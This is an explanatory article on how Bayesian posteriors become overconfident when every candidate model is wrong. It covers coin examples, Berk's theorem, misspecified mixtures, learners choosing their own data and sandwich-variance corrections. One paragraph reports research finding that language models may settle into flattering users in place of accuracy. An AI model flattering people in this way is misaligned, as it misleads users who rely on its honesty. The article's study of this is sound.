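# Overconfident Bayesian posteriors when every candidate model is wrong

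## What it means for every candidate model to be wrong

In Bayesian inference, an analyst lists candidate explanations, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities as data come in. Biologists use it to reconstruct evolutionary trees, epidemiologists to estimate how fast a virus spreads, and engineers to fit physical models to measurements. The textbook justification assumes that one of the candidates is true, which is rarely the case. When none of them is true, the calculation can still be done, and with enough data it usually puts nearly all the probability on the least wrong candidate. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) describes this as growing confidence in an incorrect model.

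### Bayes' rule with two coins

Most of the vocabulary fits into one small example. Someone tosses a coin many times, and an analyst considers two possibilities: heads has probability 0.4 on every toss, or it has probability 0.6. These two candidates make up the model class, the set of probability distributions under consideration. The prior is the probability the analyst gives each candidate before seeing any data, here one half. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability of the observed data if that candidate were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and then rescales, so that the results sum to one:

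p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / Σ p(θ′) p(y | θ′)

Here θ labels a candidate, y is the data, and the sum is over every candidate in the class (it becomes an integral when θ is continuous). The left-hand side is the posterior.

Suppose 100 tosses give 54 heads and 46 tails. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 coin by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of eight heads counts. The final odds are 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 to 1, which gives the 0.6 coin a posterior probability of 96%. A 95% credible set is a set of parameter values that holds at least 95% of the posterior probability, so the value 0.6 alone forms one. The posterior predictive distribution for the next toss averages the two candidates' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and gives heads a probability of about 0.59.

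If the coin is fair, neither candidate is true. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven in almost half of all runs of 100 tosses, so the data are unremarkable. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but the analyst is now 96% sure of a false model. The forecast has also got worse, because before the first toss it was the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which was exactly right. The tosses slightly favor the fair coin, since they are about one and a half times as probable under it as under the 0.6 coin. But leaving the fair coin out of the class gives it a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero whatever the data are.

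### Measuring how wrong a candidate is

Bayes' rule has a scale of error built into it. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.6 for heads costs 0.51 if heads comes up and 0.92 if tails does. When the observations are independent given θ, the likelihood is a product of one factor per observation, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

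−(1/n) log p(y | θ) = (1/n) Σ [−log p(yᵢ | θ)]

The right-hand side is the average log loss over n observations. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the candidate with the highest likelihood always has the lowest average log loss. On the 54 heads and 46 tails, the average is 0.697 for the 0.6 coin and 0.730 for the 0.4 coin. Over 100 tosses the difference adds up to 3.24, the logarithm of the 25.6-to-1 odds found above.

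Other scales are possible, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the usual argument for this one, which is that log loss is the only local proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating the true distribution, and local if the loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

Averaging over the true distribution instead of a finite sample leads to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If g is the true distribution and p a candidate,

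KL(g ‖ p) = E_g[log g(Y) − log p(Y)]

where E_g is the average over data Y that follow g. In words, it is the extra log loss per observation from predicting with p when g is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For a fair coin, the true distribution costs 0.693 per toss and each of the two candidates 0.714, so both have a divergence of about 0.020. They are equally wrong, and the 96% reflects nothing except the luck of one run.

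The least-wrong model is the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and its parameter value is called pseudo-true. The standard defense of the posterior predictive distribution is also based on KL divergence. Clarke and Yao (2023) show in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* that it has the smallest expected divergence from the truth if the truth is one of the candidates and the posterior gives the correct probability that each candidate is true. The fair-coin example does not meet these conditions.

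### When a model class is misspecified

Under Jewson's definition, which is the common one, a model is correctly specified if the data follow p(· ; θ*) for some parameter value θ*. It is misspecified if the data follow a distribution g that differs from p(· ; θ) for every θ. Both terms describe the whole class of distributions, so a class with one true member and a thousand false ones is correctly specified.

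In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that at least one candidate model is correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on artificial agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines it as the prior assigning at least some probability to the truth. Game theorists say such a prior has a "grain of truth".

Taken literally, the definition makes almost every model in use wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, quote the statistician David Cox, who thought it "patently absurd" that a few formulae could describe a complex biological or social system exactly. Sometimes analysts choose a wrong model deliberately. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, gives the example of replacing a complicated dependence structure with dependence between pairs, because the full model would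 take too long to run. In other cases it is unclear whether the data or the model is at fault. An outlier may be a bad measurement, or it may come from a process that the model lacks, and Jewson declines to say which is to blame.

An analyst learns little from knowing only that every candidate model is wrong. George Box, who popularized the remark that all models are wrong, advised scientists to look for the errors that matter and not worry about minor ones.

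### Is there a true model to miss?

The definition also assumes that a true distribution exists. In their 1994 book *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted statistical problems by what the analyst can assume about that distribution.

A problem is M-closed when the true model is on the list of candidate models, M, but the analyst does not know which one it is. In *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection*, Vehtari and Ojanen (2012) find few real cases that qualify. Their example is a computer simulation in which one of the candidates generated the data. They still think it is often reasonable to treat a problem as M-closed, because averaging over a limited list of models has predicted well in practice.

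An M-complete problem has a true model that the analyst can conceive of but cannot use, or prefers not to. Clarke and Yao give the example of genes and the proteins attached to chromosomes. A biologist can believe that an accurate model of their interactions exists without having access to its details. They suggest that most people who gather data see themselves in this position.

In M-open problems, no one can write down a true model, but definitions of the term differ. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues apply it to cases where the analyst knows that the true model is not among the candidates but cannot specify it, perhaps for lack of time or expertise. Clarke and Yao (Yuling Yao, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper) go further and drop the assumption that a stable process generates the data. They compare the task to reading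 Shakespeare's complete works as a string of letters and trying to produce a 155th sonnet. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians have not settled where M-complete ends and M-open begins.

*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) applies the stricter view to the whole social world. Suppose two out of three people with the same recorded characteristics default on a loan. According to the paper, no true probability of default underlies that figure, and a lender can only look for decision rules that work well on average.

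If that is right, there is no g from which to compute KL(g ‖ p), and "least wrong" means little beyond the data already in hand. Large-sample theorems assume the data come from some distribution, so *Frequentist Oracle Properties* takes M-complete as its working assumption. Most of the theory of wrong models rests on the same assumption, which makes its results harder to apply to loan defaults than to genes.

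### Three kinds of doubt

Economists distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a person relying on a model can face. Risk is the randomness that remains even when the model is known. Model ambiguity is doubt about which of several candidate models is best. Model misspecification is doubt about whether any of them is adequate.

*Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) used decks of cards to study this distinction. In the main experiment, 125 university students faced bets that paid €20 or nothing depending on the color of a card. One deck was half black and half red, so the students knew the odds. Another was either 25% or 75% black, and the students weren't told how likely each composition was. A further deck probably had one of those two compositions but might have had some other, unstated one. On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected winnings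 to avoid not knowing which of the two compositions applied, and a further 5.3% to avoid the possibility that neither did. Risk professionals drew much the same distinctions in a follow-up.

Outside the laboratory, experts take the place of the decks. They give different probabilities that a building will catch fire, and perhaps none of them is right.

The posterior measures only the doubt about which candidate is best. Each candidate already accounts for chance variation in the data. The posterior leaves out doubt about the whole class because Bayes' rule divides by a sum over the candidates alone, which makes their probabilities sum to one however badly they all fit. Suppose the two-coin analyst sees 95 heads in 100 tosses. The surplus of heads over tails is now 90, and the posterior probability of the 0.6 coin is within a trillionth of one. Yet a 0.6 coin would produce 95 or more heads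 less than once in a trillion runs. Anyone looking at the tosses would reject both candidates, but nothing in the posterior shows that they should.

Averaging the candidates' forecasts does not restore the missing uncertainty. The posterior predictive distribution combines chance with disagreement among the candidates, and candidates that share an error do not disagree about it. *DEUP* (2021), a machine-learning paper on predicting a model's own errors, warns that a learner that uses this disagreement to measure its ignorance can be "confidently wrong". Machine-learning researchers usually call this ignorance epistemic uncertainty. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) observes that most practitioners leave misspecification out of it, which the paper says might be acceptable if the model class were large enough to contain the truth.

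Decision theorists have therefore added a separate term for the missing doubt. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule in which a decision maker judges each option by its worst case over all distributions, including those outside the class, with a penalty that makes a distribution count for less the further it lies from the class. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, interprets the same doubt without reference to a true distribution. Someone who doubts only which candidate is best expects further evidence to settle their beliefs on one member of the class, but someone who fears misspecification will not commit to that expectation.

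### A wrong prior and a wrong likelihood

The likelihood is usually a bigger worry than the prior when the problem is false certainty. Critics of Bayesian methods have long focused on the prior, however, because other schools of statistics have no counterpart to it, and Jewson notes that research on robustness did the same.

Suppose an analyst starts out 99% sure that the coin is the 0.4 one, when it is really the 0.6 one. On average, heads outnumber tails by one in every five tosses. At that rate, the odds are even after about 57 tosses and 99 to 1 in favor of the truth after about 113. If the coin is fair, no number of tosses will lead the same analyst to 0.5. Jewson makes the general point for models with finitely many parameters, which is that the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, but more data generally does not correct a misspecified model.

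More data does not always correct a bad prior. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data, and in the two-coin example this is the same fault as an incomplete class. Priors also keep some influence when analysts compare whole models. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it cuts the posterior probability of the model that contains it roughly tenfold. Neural networks have a related weakness, because training methods push them toward simple solutions much as a prior would. The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows that this push can badly distort uncertainty estimates even when the network could represent the true function.

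In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) distinguish doubt about the models from doubt about the weights assigned to them. One of their decision makers trusts the models but is unsure of the weights. Another has settled on the weights but distrusts the models, and so looks for decisions that also work well under statistically similar alternatives.

### Why this matters for AI

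Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that answer questions with posterior probabilities over theories of the world, as in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal. These probabilities would reflect doubt about which theory in the set is best, but not about whether any of them is true. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to expect the set to be incomplete, because a system that is part of the world would need a complete model of itself to model the world completely, and that model would not fit inside it. According to the essay, without realizability (the assumption that the set contains the true theory), total log loss still stays within a fixed margin of the best candidate's, but the probabilities may not match observed frequencies and estimates of hidden quantities may be poor. The system could then report a 1% probability of harm for a type of action that causes harm far more often.

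## Where the posterior goes when no candidate is true

When observations are independent, the posterior usually closes in on the least-wrong candidate exponentially fast, even if that candidate is a poor one.

### Why the odds grow exponentially

Take two candidates, p₁ and p₂, with equal prior probabilities. Each observation multiplies the odds by one likelihood ratio, so the log odds are a sum:

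log [P(p₁ | y) / P(p₂ | y)] = Σ log [p₁(yᵢ) / p₂(yᵢ)]

If the observations come independently from a true distribution g, each term in the sum has the mean

E_g[log p₁(Y) − log p₂(Y)] = KL(g ‖ p₂) − KL(g ‖ p₁)

because the terms in log g cancel. By the law of large numbers, the sum after n observations is close to n times this gap, so the odds on the less wrong candidate grow roughly as exp(n × gap). Only the difference between the divergences matters. Two candidates with divergences of 5.00 and 5.07 separate at the same average rate as two with divergences of 0 and 0.07, although one of the second pair is true.

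Suppose a coin is fair and an analyst considers only two heads probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7. Their divergences from the fair coin are 0.020 and 0.087, a gap of about 0.067 nats per toss (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If exactly 50 of 100 tosses are heads, the odds are about 800 to 1 for 0.4 over 0.7. With an even split of 1,000 tosses, they rise to about 10²⁹ to 1, although 0.4 is still just as far from the true probability.

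Individual runs vary considerably around these figures. After 100 tosses, the log odds have a mean of 6.7 and a standard deviation of 6.3, and about 14% of runs favor the 0.7 coin, the worse of the two. The mean grows in proportion to n but the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so after 1,000 tosses fewer than one run in 2,000 favors the worse coin.

The analyst could have predicted the coin perfectly by keeping two thirds of the probability on 0.4 and one third on 0.7, since that average is exactly 0.5. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain why the posterior doesn't stay there. Among all ways of distributing weight Q over the candidates, the ordinary posterior is the one that minimizes

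(average over Q of each candidate's own log loss per observation) + KL(Q ‖ prior)/n

The second term penalizes moving away from the prior, and it has less influence as n grows. The first term averages the candidates' individual scores. That average can't be lower than the best single score, so the minimum eventually puts all the weight on one candidate, even when a mixture would forecast better.

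### Berk's theorem

Most models have a continuous range of parameter values, so the result has to cover regions and not just pairs. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set that he called the asymptotic carrier. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version with a rate. Let C be any closed set of parameter values that contains none of the least-wrong ones, and let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest overall. Then

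P(θ in C | y) ≤ L · exp(−n(ρ − εₙ))

where L is a constant and εₙ goes to zero with probability one.

The conditions in this version are:

- The observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.
- The parameter set is closed and bounded.
- The likelihood varies continuously with the parameter, and the ratio between a candidate's probability for an observation and the true one stays within limits that have a finite average.
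- The prior density stays above some positive number everywhere.

The proof extends the two-candidate argument. The law of large numbers brings each candidate's average log likelihood ratio close to its expected value, and the middle two conditions ensure this for all parameter values at once. The last condition ensures that the prior puts some probability near the best candidates, so the denominator in Bayes' rule does not shrink as fast as the weight on C. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, adding a limit on the complexity of the class. The posterior can fail to settle on the best candidate when such conditions do not hold.

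The least-wrong candidate may not have the parameter value nearest the truth. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the candidates are 0.2 and 0.01, the posterior concentrates on 0.2, although 0.01 is slightly nearer. The 0.01 candidate gives heads a tenth of its true probability, which adds heavily to its log loss.

An older result by the mathematician Joseph Doob shows that an analyst should expect, with probability one, that their beliefs will converge, but that probability is calculated from the analyst's own prior and candidate models. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the argument doesn't carry over to data from a distribution outside the candidate class, so Doob's result can make Bayesian learning look safer than it is. When no candidate is true, maximum likelihood estimates converge on the same least-wrong value as the posterior.

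### When the candidates are equally wrong

When several candidates tie for the smallest divergence, Berk's theorem implies that the posterior concentrates on them, but it does not determine how much weight each one gets.

The two-coin example is such a tie. With a fair coin and candidates of 0.4 and 0.6, the log odds on the 0.6 coin are 0.405 × (heads − tails). Each toss moves them up or down by 0.405 with equal probability, so they follow a random walk without drift. Their typical distance from zero grows as √n, so after many tosses the posterior usually puts nearly all its probability on one of the two candidates.

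A lead of 12 heads or 12 tails is enough to give one candidate a posterior probability above 0.99. This happens in about 27% of runs of 100 tosses. The chance rises to 73% at 1,000 tosses and 91% at 10,000, as Yang and Zhu (2018) calculated in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a paper on evolutionary trees that introduced this pair of candidates as a "fair-coin paradox". Each candidate is favored in half of these cases.

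In a run of 1,000 tosses with 515 heads and 485 tails, the surplus of 30 heads gives odds of 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000 to 1, for the 0.6 coin over the 0.4 coin. More than a third of runs with a fair coin are at least this uneven. These tosses are about 1.7 million times as probable with a fair coin as with the 0.6 coin.

As the tossing continues, the random walk returns to zero infinitely often and also reaches every height. The posterior therefore keeps swinging between near certainty in one candidate and near certainty in the other, for any prior that gives both some weight. An analyst with a single dataset sees only one point on the walk. Esponda and Pouzo credit this example of non-convergence to Berk's 1966 paper.

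Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties behave the same way for a long time. Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 candidate with 0.42, which is less wrong than 0.6, so its posterior probability must eventually approach 1. The 0.6 coin still had a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses. The data favor 0.42 by an average of only 0.0074 nats per toss, so its accumulated advantage takes about 2,400 tosses to match one standard deviation of the noise.

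### Overconfident model probabilities in economics and neuroscience

Published model comparisons can be just as unstable. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reexamined a well-known model of the economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters. Smets and Wouters had compared their base model with eight variants, each of which fixed certain parameters. One variant had a probability of 0.99, but they continued with the base model, which had a probability of 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of the original time series 1,000 times to imitate fresh datasets. In 35% of the resamples, some model had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same one, and five different models reached that level across the resamples.

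The second case was a brain-imaging study of where speech signals enter a network of three regions. The published analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00 of being the entry point. Resampling the 25 subjects produced conclusive evidence for a different region in a noticeable share of cases. Resampled data only approximate a new sample, but a result this sensitive to which subjects took part hardly supports a probability of 1.00.

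To find out what drives the instability, Oelrich and colleagues worked out how much the log Bayes factor varies between datasets. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give the data, each averaged over its own parameters. For two linear regressions that assume the same noise variance σ², when the true variance is σ*²,

Var(log B₁₂) = (σ*²/σ²) · ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² · ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

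Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the two models' best approximations to the true averages, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The variance is large when the two approximations are very different, when each model is flexible in ways the other is not, and when both underestimate the noise. The variance does not depend directly on how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more from each other.

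This counts against the common advice to compare a few widely different models to cover the possibilities. The formula predicts exaggerated certainty when there are only a few. Embedding the models in a continuous family helps because every model then has close neighbors. A post about the paper on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), describes an unresolved difficulty. The blogger is usually content with ordinary Bayes for continuous parameters but not for discrete models, yet either kind of problem can be rewritten as the other.

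### Counting groups with the wrong shape

Sometimes no candidate model is the least wrong. Biologists who want to know how many cell types a tissue contains often fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of k groups, each following a standard distribution such as the normal. Combining a prior over k with the data then gives a posterior for the number of groups.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that the posterior for the number of groups diverges if the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong. For every finite k, the posterior probability of k groups goes to zero as the data accumulate. The theorem assumes that mixtures of that shape can approximate the true distribution as closely as one likes, and that the prior gives weight to those approximations. It also needs some regularity conditions,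 which normal distributions meet.

The proof first shows that the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution. It then shows that, for any k, mixtures with at most k groups can't get closer than some fixed distance, so their posterior probability goes to zero. Adding groups can always reduce the divergence, but never to zero. The estimate of the overall distribution therefore keeps improving while the answer to the biologist's question gets worse.

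In simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted normal mixtures to data from one or two groups. When the groups were normally distributed, the posterior concentrated on the right number. When they followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimated number kept rising as the sample grew to 10,000. The same happened when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. On gene-expression data from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with a subset of 100 cells, but the number kept rising as the subset grew.

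The gene-expression model was deliberately simple, and the inferred number of groups might grow more slowly under a better one. Cai and colleagues also allow that this number may still be useful for a finite sample if the analyst checks how it changes with sample size. Capping the number of groups doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates at the cap.

### Learners that choose their own data

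In all these cases, the data do not depend on what the analyst believes. But a firm that sets prices, or a scientist who picks the next experiment, influences the data available to learn from. The least wrong candidate then depends on their choices, because a model may fit well under one course of action and badly under another.

Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium for this situation in 2016. A pattern of behavior is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action in it is optimal under a single belief, and that belief gives weight only to the candidates with the smallest average KL divergence on the data the behavior generates. If a learner's actions settle down, they settle on such an equilibrium.

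One of their examples is an overconfident worker who tries to learn the return on their work, where average output is (ability + effort) × return. The true ability and the true return are both 1, but the worker is certain that their ability is 2. They choose effort a to maximize expected output minus a²/2, so their effort equals their estimate of the return. If they start with the correct return, they choose an effort of 1 and produce 2 on average, but they expected 3. They blame the return and lower their estimate to 2/3. They then work less, which makes their supposed ability a larger part of the expected output, and the estimate falls again, to 0.625. It settles at about 0.618, where the worker expects an average output of 1.618 and gets it, so the worker can't detect the mistake from average output.

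In other cases beliefs cycle. Suppose a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and would sell an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes a straight-line demand curve but considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5, while the true values are 42 and 4. At a price of 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100 against the current 68, so the seller raises the price. At a price of 10, the best-fitting lines predict sales of at least 26 units at the low price, so the seller cuts it again, and the price never settles. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the high price one time in 36 over the long run. Esponda and Pouzo also report that Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) found that learners who plan ahead may always see a benefit in experimenting, and so keep changing their actions where shortsighted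 learners would have settled.

A learner can fail to find the truth even when its model is correct. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a learner who correctly assumes a straight line with unknown intercept and slope, and who chooses each input based on current beliefs. Under mild conditions the learner almost never finds the true line, because the inputs become too similar to separate the slope from the intercept. More varied data would correct this learner but would not fix misspecification, because the truth would still be missing from the model class.

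In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language models that tell users what they want to hear. In their theory, a system that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy either settles on flattery or alternates between flattery and honesty, depending on the rewards. They report matching patterns in six model families. The theory assumes that a language model acts on beliefs it updates from feedback, and similar behavior could have other causes.

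Choosing data for their information value can also make a wrong model's predictions worse. Bayesian experimental design picks the input expected to give the most information about the parameters, and for a straight-line model that is always one end of the available range. Suppose the true curve is 1 + 2x − 0.5x² and x runs from −2 to 2. A line fitted to measurements at the two ends passes through −1 at the center, where the curve is at 1. Its mean squared error over the whole range is six times that of the best line, and more measurements at the ends concentrate the posterior further on this poor fit.

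Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide such errors into three parts. If f* is the truth, f̄ the best function in the class and f̂ the learned one,

error = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

where the averages are over the inputs that matter in use. The first part is fixed by the class, and the second comes from learning the wrong member of it. The third is positive when the two errors point the same way, which Tang and colleagues call amplification, and negative when they offset each other. It is zero for the straight line above, where all the extra damage is in the second part. In a simulated search for sound sources, the error of the standard method rose slightly as it collected more data, even though its inputs became more representative. Tang and colleagues suspect amplification. A selection rule of theirs that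 also favors representative inputs and offsetting errors had the lowest error in all three of their simulated settings. In two of them it chose the least representative inputs of any method, so representativeness alone can't explain the gain.

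## Why credible intervals have the wrong width, and how to correct them

Even when the posterior settles near the least-wrong value, its width can be wrong. The width reflects how precise the estimate would be if the model were true, and the real precision may be quite different. So a 95% credible interval may contain the least-wrong value in far fewer or far more than 95% of repeated datasets.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem for a true model

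If the model is true, Bayesian and non-Bayesian intervals nearly agree in large samples. Let θ* be the true parameter value, n the number of independent observations, and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate (the value with the highest likelihood). The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that the posterior approaches a normal distribution as n grows:

θ | y ≈ N(θ̂, I⁻¹/n)

The Fisher information, I, measures how much information one observation provides about θ. The approximation holds in the sense that the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set goes to zero. The theorem requires a smooth model with finitely many parameters, in which different parameter values give different distributions, and a prior density that is continuous and positive near θ*. The theorem doesn't cover the two-coin example, because the parameter there has only two possible values.

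In large samples, the variance of the estimate θ̂ around θ* across datasets is also I⁻¹/n. Because this matches the posterior variance, a 95% credible interval contains θ* in about 95% of datasets. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) traces the first such results to Laplace in 1820.

### The version for a false model

Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that the posterior also approaches a normal distribution when the model is false. From here on, θ* stands for the least-wrong value. Two quantities take the place of the Fisher information:

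- H is the curvature (second derivative) of the expected log loss at θ*. A large H means that the expected loss rises steeply on either side of the best value.
- J is the variance of the gradient (first derivative) of a single observation's log loss at θ*. A large J means that individual observations pull the estimate strongly in different directions.

With several parameters, both are matrices. The posterior and the estimate then behave as follows:

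posterior: θ | y ≈ N(θ̂, H⁻¹/n)

estimate: θ̂ ≈ N(θ*, H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n)

Statisticians call the second variance the sandwich variance, with J as the filling between two slices of H⁻¹.

For one parameter, both formulas follow from a short calculation. Near θ̂, the total log loss exceeds its minimum by about ½nH(θ − θ̂)². The posterior is roughly proportional to the exponential of minus this amount, which is a normal curve with variance 1/(nH). The variance of the estimate comes from the average gradient of the loss. At θ*, this gradient has mean zero, because θ* minimizes the expected loss, and variance J/n. At θ̂ it is zero, and between the two points it changes by about H per unit of θ. So θ̂ − θ* is about minus the average gradient at θ* divided by H, which has variance J/(nH²).

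If the model is true, H and J both equal the Fisher information I, and the sandwich variance reduces to I⁻¹/n. H and J are equal because the model's probabilities sum to one for every θ, but this holds only when the averages in H and J use the model's own probabilities. When the data come from another distribution, H and J can differ by any amount.

The conditions are close to those for a true model. Kleijn and van der Vaart require a single least-wrong value θ*, with positive curvature around it, and a log likelihood that doesn't change too abruptly with θ. The posterior must also already concentrate around θ* at rate 1/√n.

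### A wrong variance and ignored dependence

Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of some measurements using a normal model with variance 1. The measurements are normal, but their variance is 4. The least-wrong mean is still the true mean, so the wrong variance does not change which mean the model estimates.

The log loss of a measurement y is (y − θ)²/2 plus a constant, with gradient θ − y and curvature 1, so H is 1 and J is 4. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, while the sample mean has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on each side, which is 0.98 standard deviations of the sample mean. If the sample mean is normally distributed, the interval contains the true mean 67% of the time.

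The coverage is 67% whether there are ten measurements or ten million, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate. If the true variance were 16, the coverage would be 38%.

The analyst can also be underconfident. If the true variance is 0.25, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be. It extends 3.92 true standard deviations on each side and covers the mean in 99.99% of datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model to show that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

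The analyst could fix this example by treating the variance as unknown and estimating it from the data. That would not help with dependence between observations, which is often harder to spot. Suppose each of a long series of readings has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on. For readings with variance σ²,

variance of the mean ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19σ²/n

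A model that treats the readings as independent gives σ²/n for the variance of the mean. Its standard error is too small by a factor of √19, or about 4.4, and its 95% intervals cover the true mean about 35% of the time. A thousand such readings contain as much information about the mean as 53 independent ones.

The sandwich formula also fails if it ignores dependence between observations. J must then include the covariances between the gradients of different observations, which the spread of individual gradients does not measure. For dependent data, *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) suggests estimators that allow for autocorrelation, or resampling methods designed for time series.

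### Methods that correct the width

Several methods aim to give the posterior the sandwich variance. In the variance-4 example, each of them should double its standard deviation.

The most direct is the sandwich posterior that the economist Ulrich Müller proposed in 2013. The analyst fits the model as usual, estimates H and J at the posterior mean θ̄, and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same center and the sandwich variance. Another way is to keep the simulated draws from the original posterior and stretch them:

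θ_new = θ̄ + H⁻¹J^½H^½(θ − θ̄)

With one parameter, the stretching factor is √(J/H), which is 2 in the example. As justification, Bochkina cites Müller's argument that decisions based on the artificial posterior generally have a lower expected loss in large samples. The gain depends on the decision. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, both posteriors lead to the same estimate, but the width matters to someone choosing the height of a flood wall.

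Müller's method needs second derivatives, which can be hard to compute or unstable. Frazier and colleagues add that the normal approximation is poor in small samples or near the edge of a parameter's range, where stretching can produce impossible values, such as a negative variance. They also object that the method applies a non-Bayesian principle to the output of a Bayesian calculation.

Curvature adjustment changes the likelihood instead of the draws. Mathieu Ribatet, Daniel Cooley and Anthony Davison proposed it in 2012 for models of spatial extremes, where analysts often replace the full likelihood with a product over pairs of locations. This product treats overlapping information as independent. The adjustment evaluates the likelihood at θ̂ + A(θ − θ̂) instead of at θ, where the matrix A satisfies AᵀHA = HJ⁻¹H. In the variance-4 example, A is ½, so a value two units from the estimate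 gets the likelihood that a value one unit away had in the original model. The prior can stay the same, so values it rules out stay ruled out. The method still requires θ̂ and estimates of H and J before sampling starts, and J is usually harder to estimate. According to Bochkina, the method appears to work in practice but doesn't yet have a decision-theoretic justification.

Frazier and colleagues avoid second derivatives by building a posterior from the gradient of the log likelihood, known as the score. If m(θ) is the sum of the observations' scores and W(θ) an estimate of the variance of a single score, they replace the log likelihood with

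−m(θ)ᵀ W(θ)⁻¹ m(θ) / (2n)

and multiply the result by a factor that depends on the determinant of W. Near the estimate, m(θ) is about nH(θ̂ − θ), so the expression becomes a normal curve with variance H⁻¹WH⁻¹/n. The curvature enters through the way the score changes with θ, and the analyst never has to calculate it. In the variance-4 example, m(θ) is n(ȳ − θ), where ȳ is the sample mean, and W is the sample variance, so the posterior variance is about 4/n.

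Frazier and colleagues tested the method on a model of yes-or-no outcomes that depend on measured variables and an unobserved effect for each individual. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations. When the unobserved effects had heavier tails than the model assumed, ordinary 95% intervals for the first two coefficients covered the true values about 84% of the time, and the method's score-based intervals covered them about 95% of the time. When the model was correct, the score-based intervals were somewhat too wide and covered the true values 97% to 98% of the time, while the ordinary ones covered them 91% to 94% of the time. In another simulation, the data had variance 4 but the model assumed variance 1. Intervals for the median covered it 67% of the time before the correction and 94% after.

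The score-based posterior needs a gradient at every step of the sampling, and if the model has unobserved variables, that gradient must be estimated by simulation. The expected score must be zero only at the least-wrong value. Otherwise the method would favor any point where the likelihood is flat, including a minimum. If there are more parameters than observations, the usual estimate of W has no inverse.

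The infinitesimal jackknife works from the draws that an analyst already has. Ryan Giordano and Tamara Broderick, who developed the Bayesian form, start from the effect on the posterior mean of giving one observation slightly more weight. This effect equals a covariance within the posterior, between θ and that observation's log likelihood. For one parameter, the squared effects add up to an estimate of the sandwich variance:

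variance of the posterior mean ≈ Σ Cov(θ, log p(yᵢ | θ) | y)²

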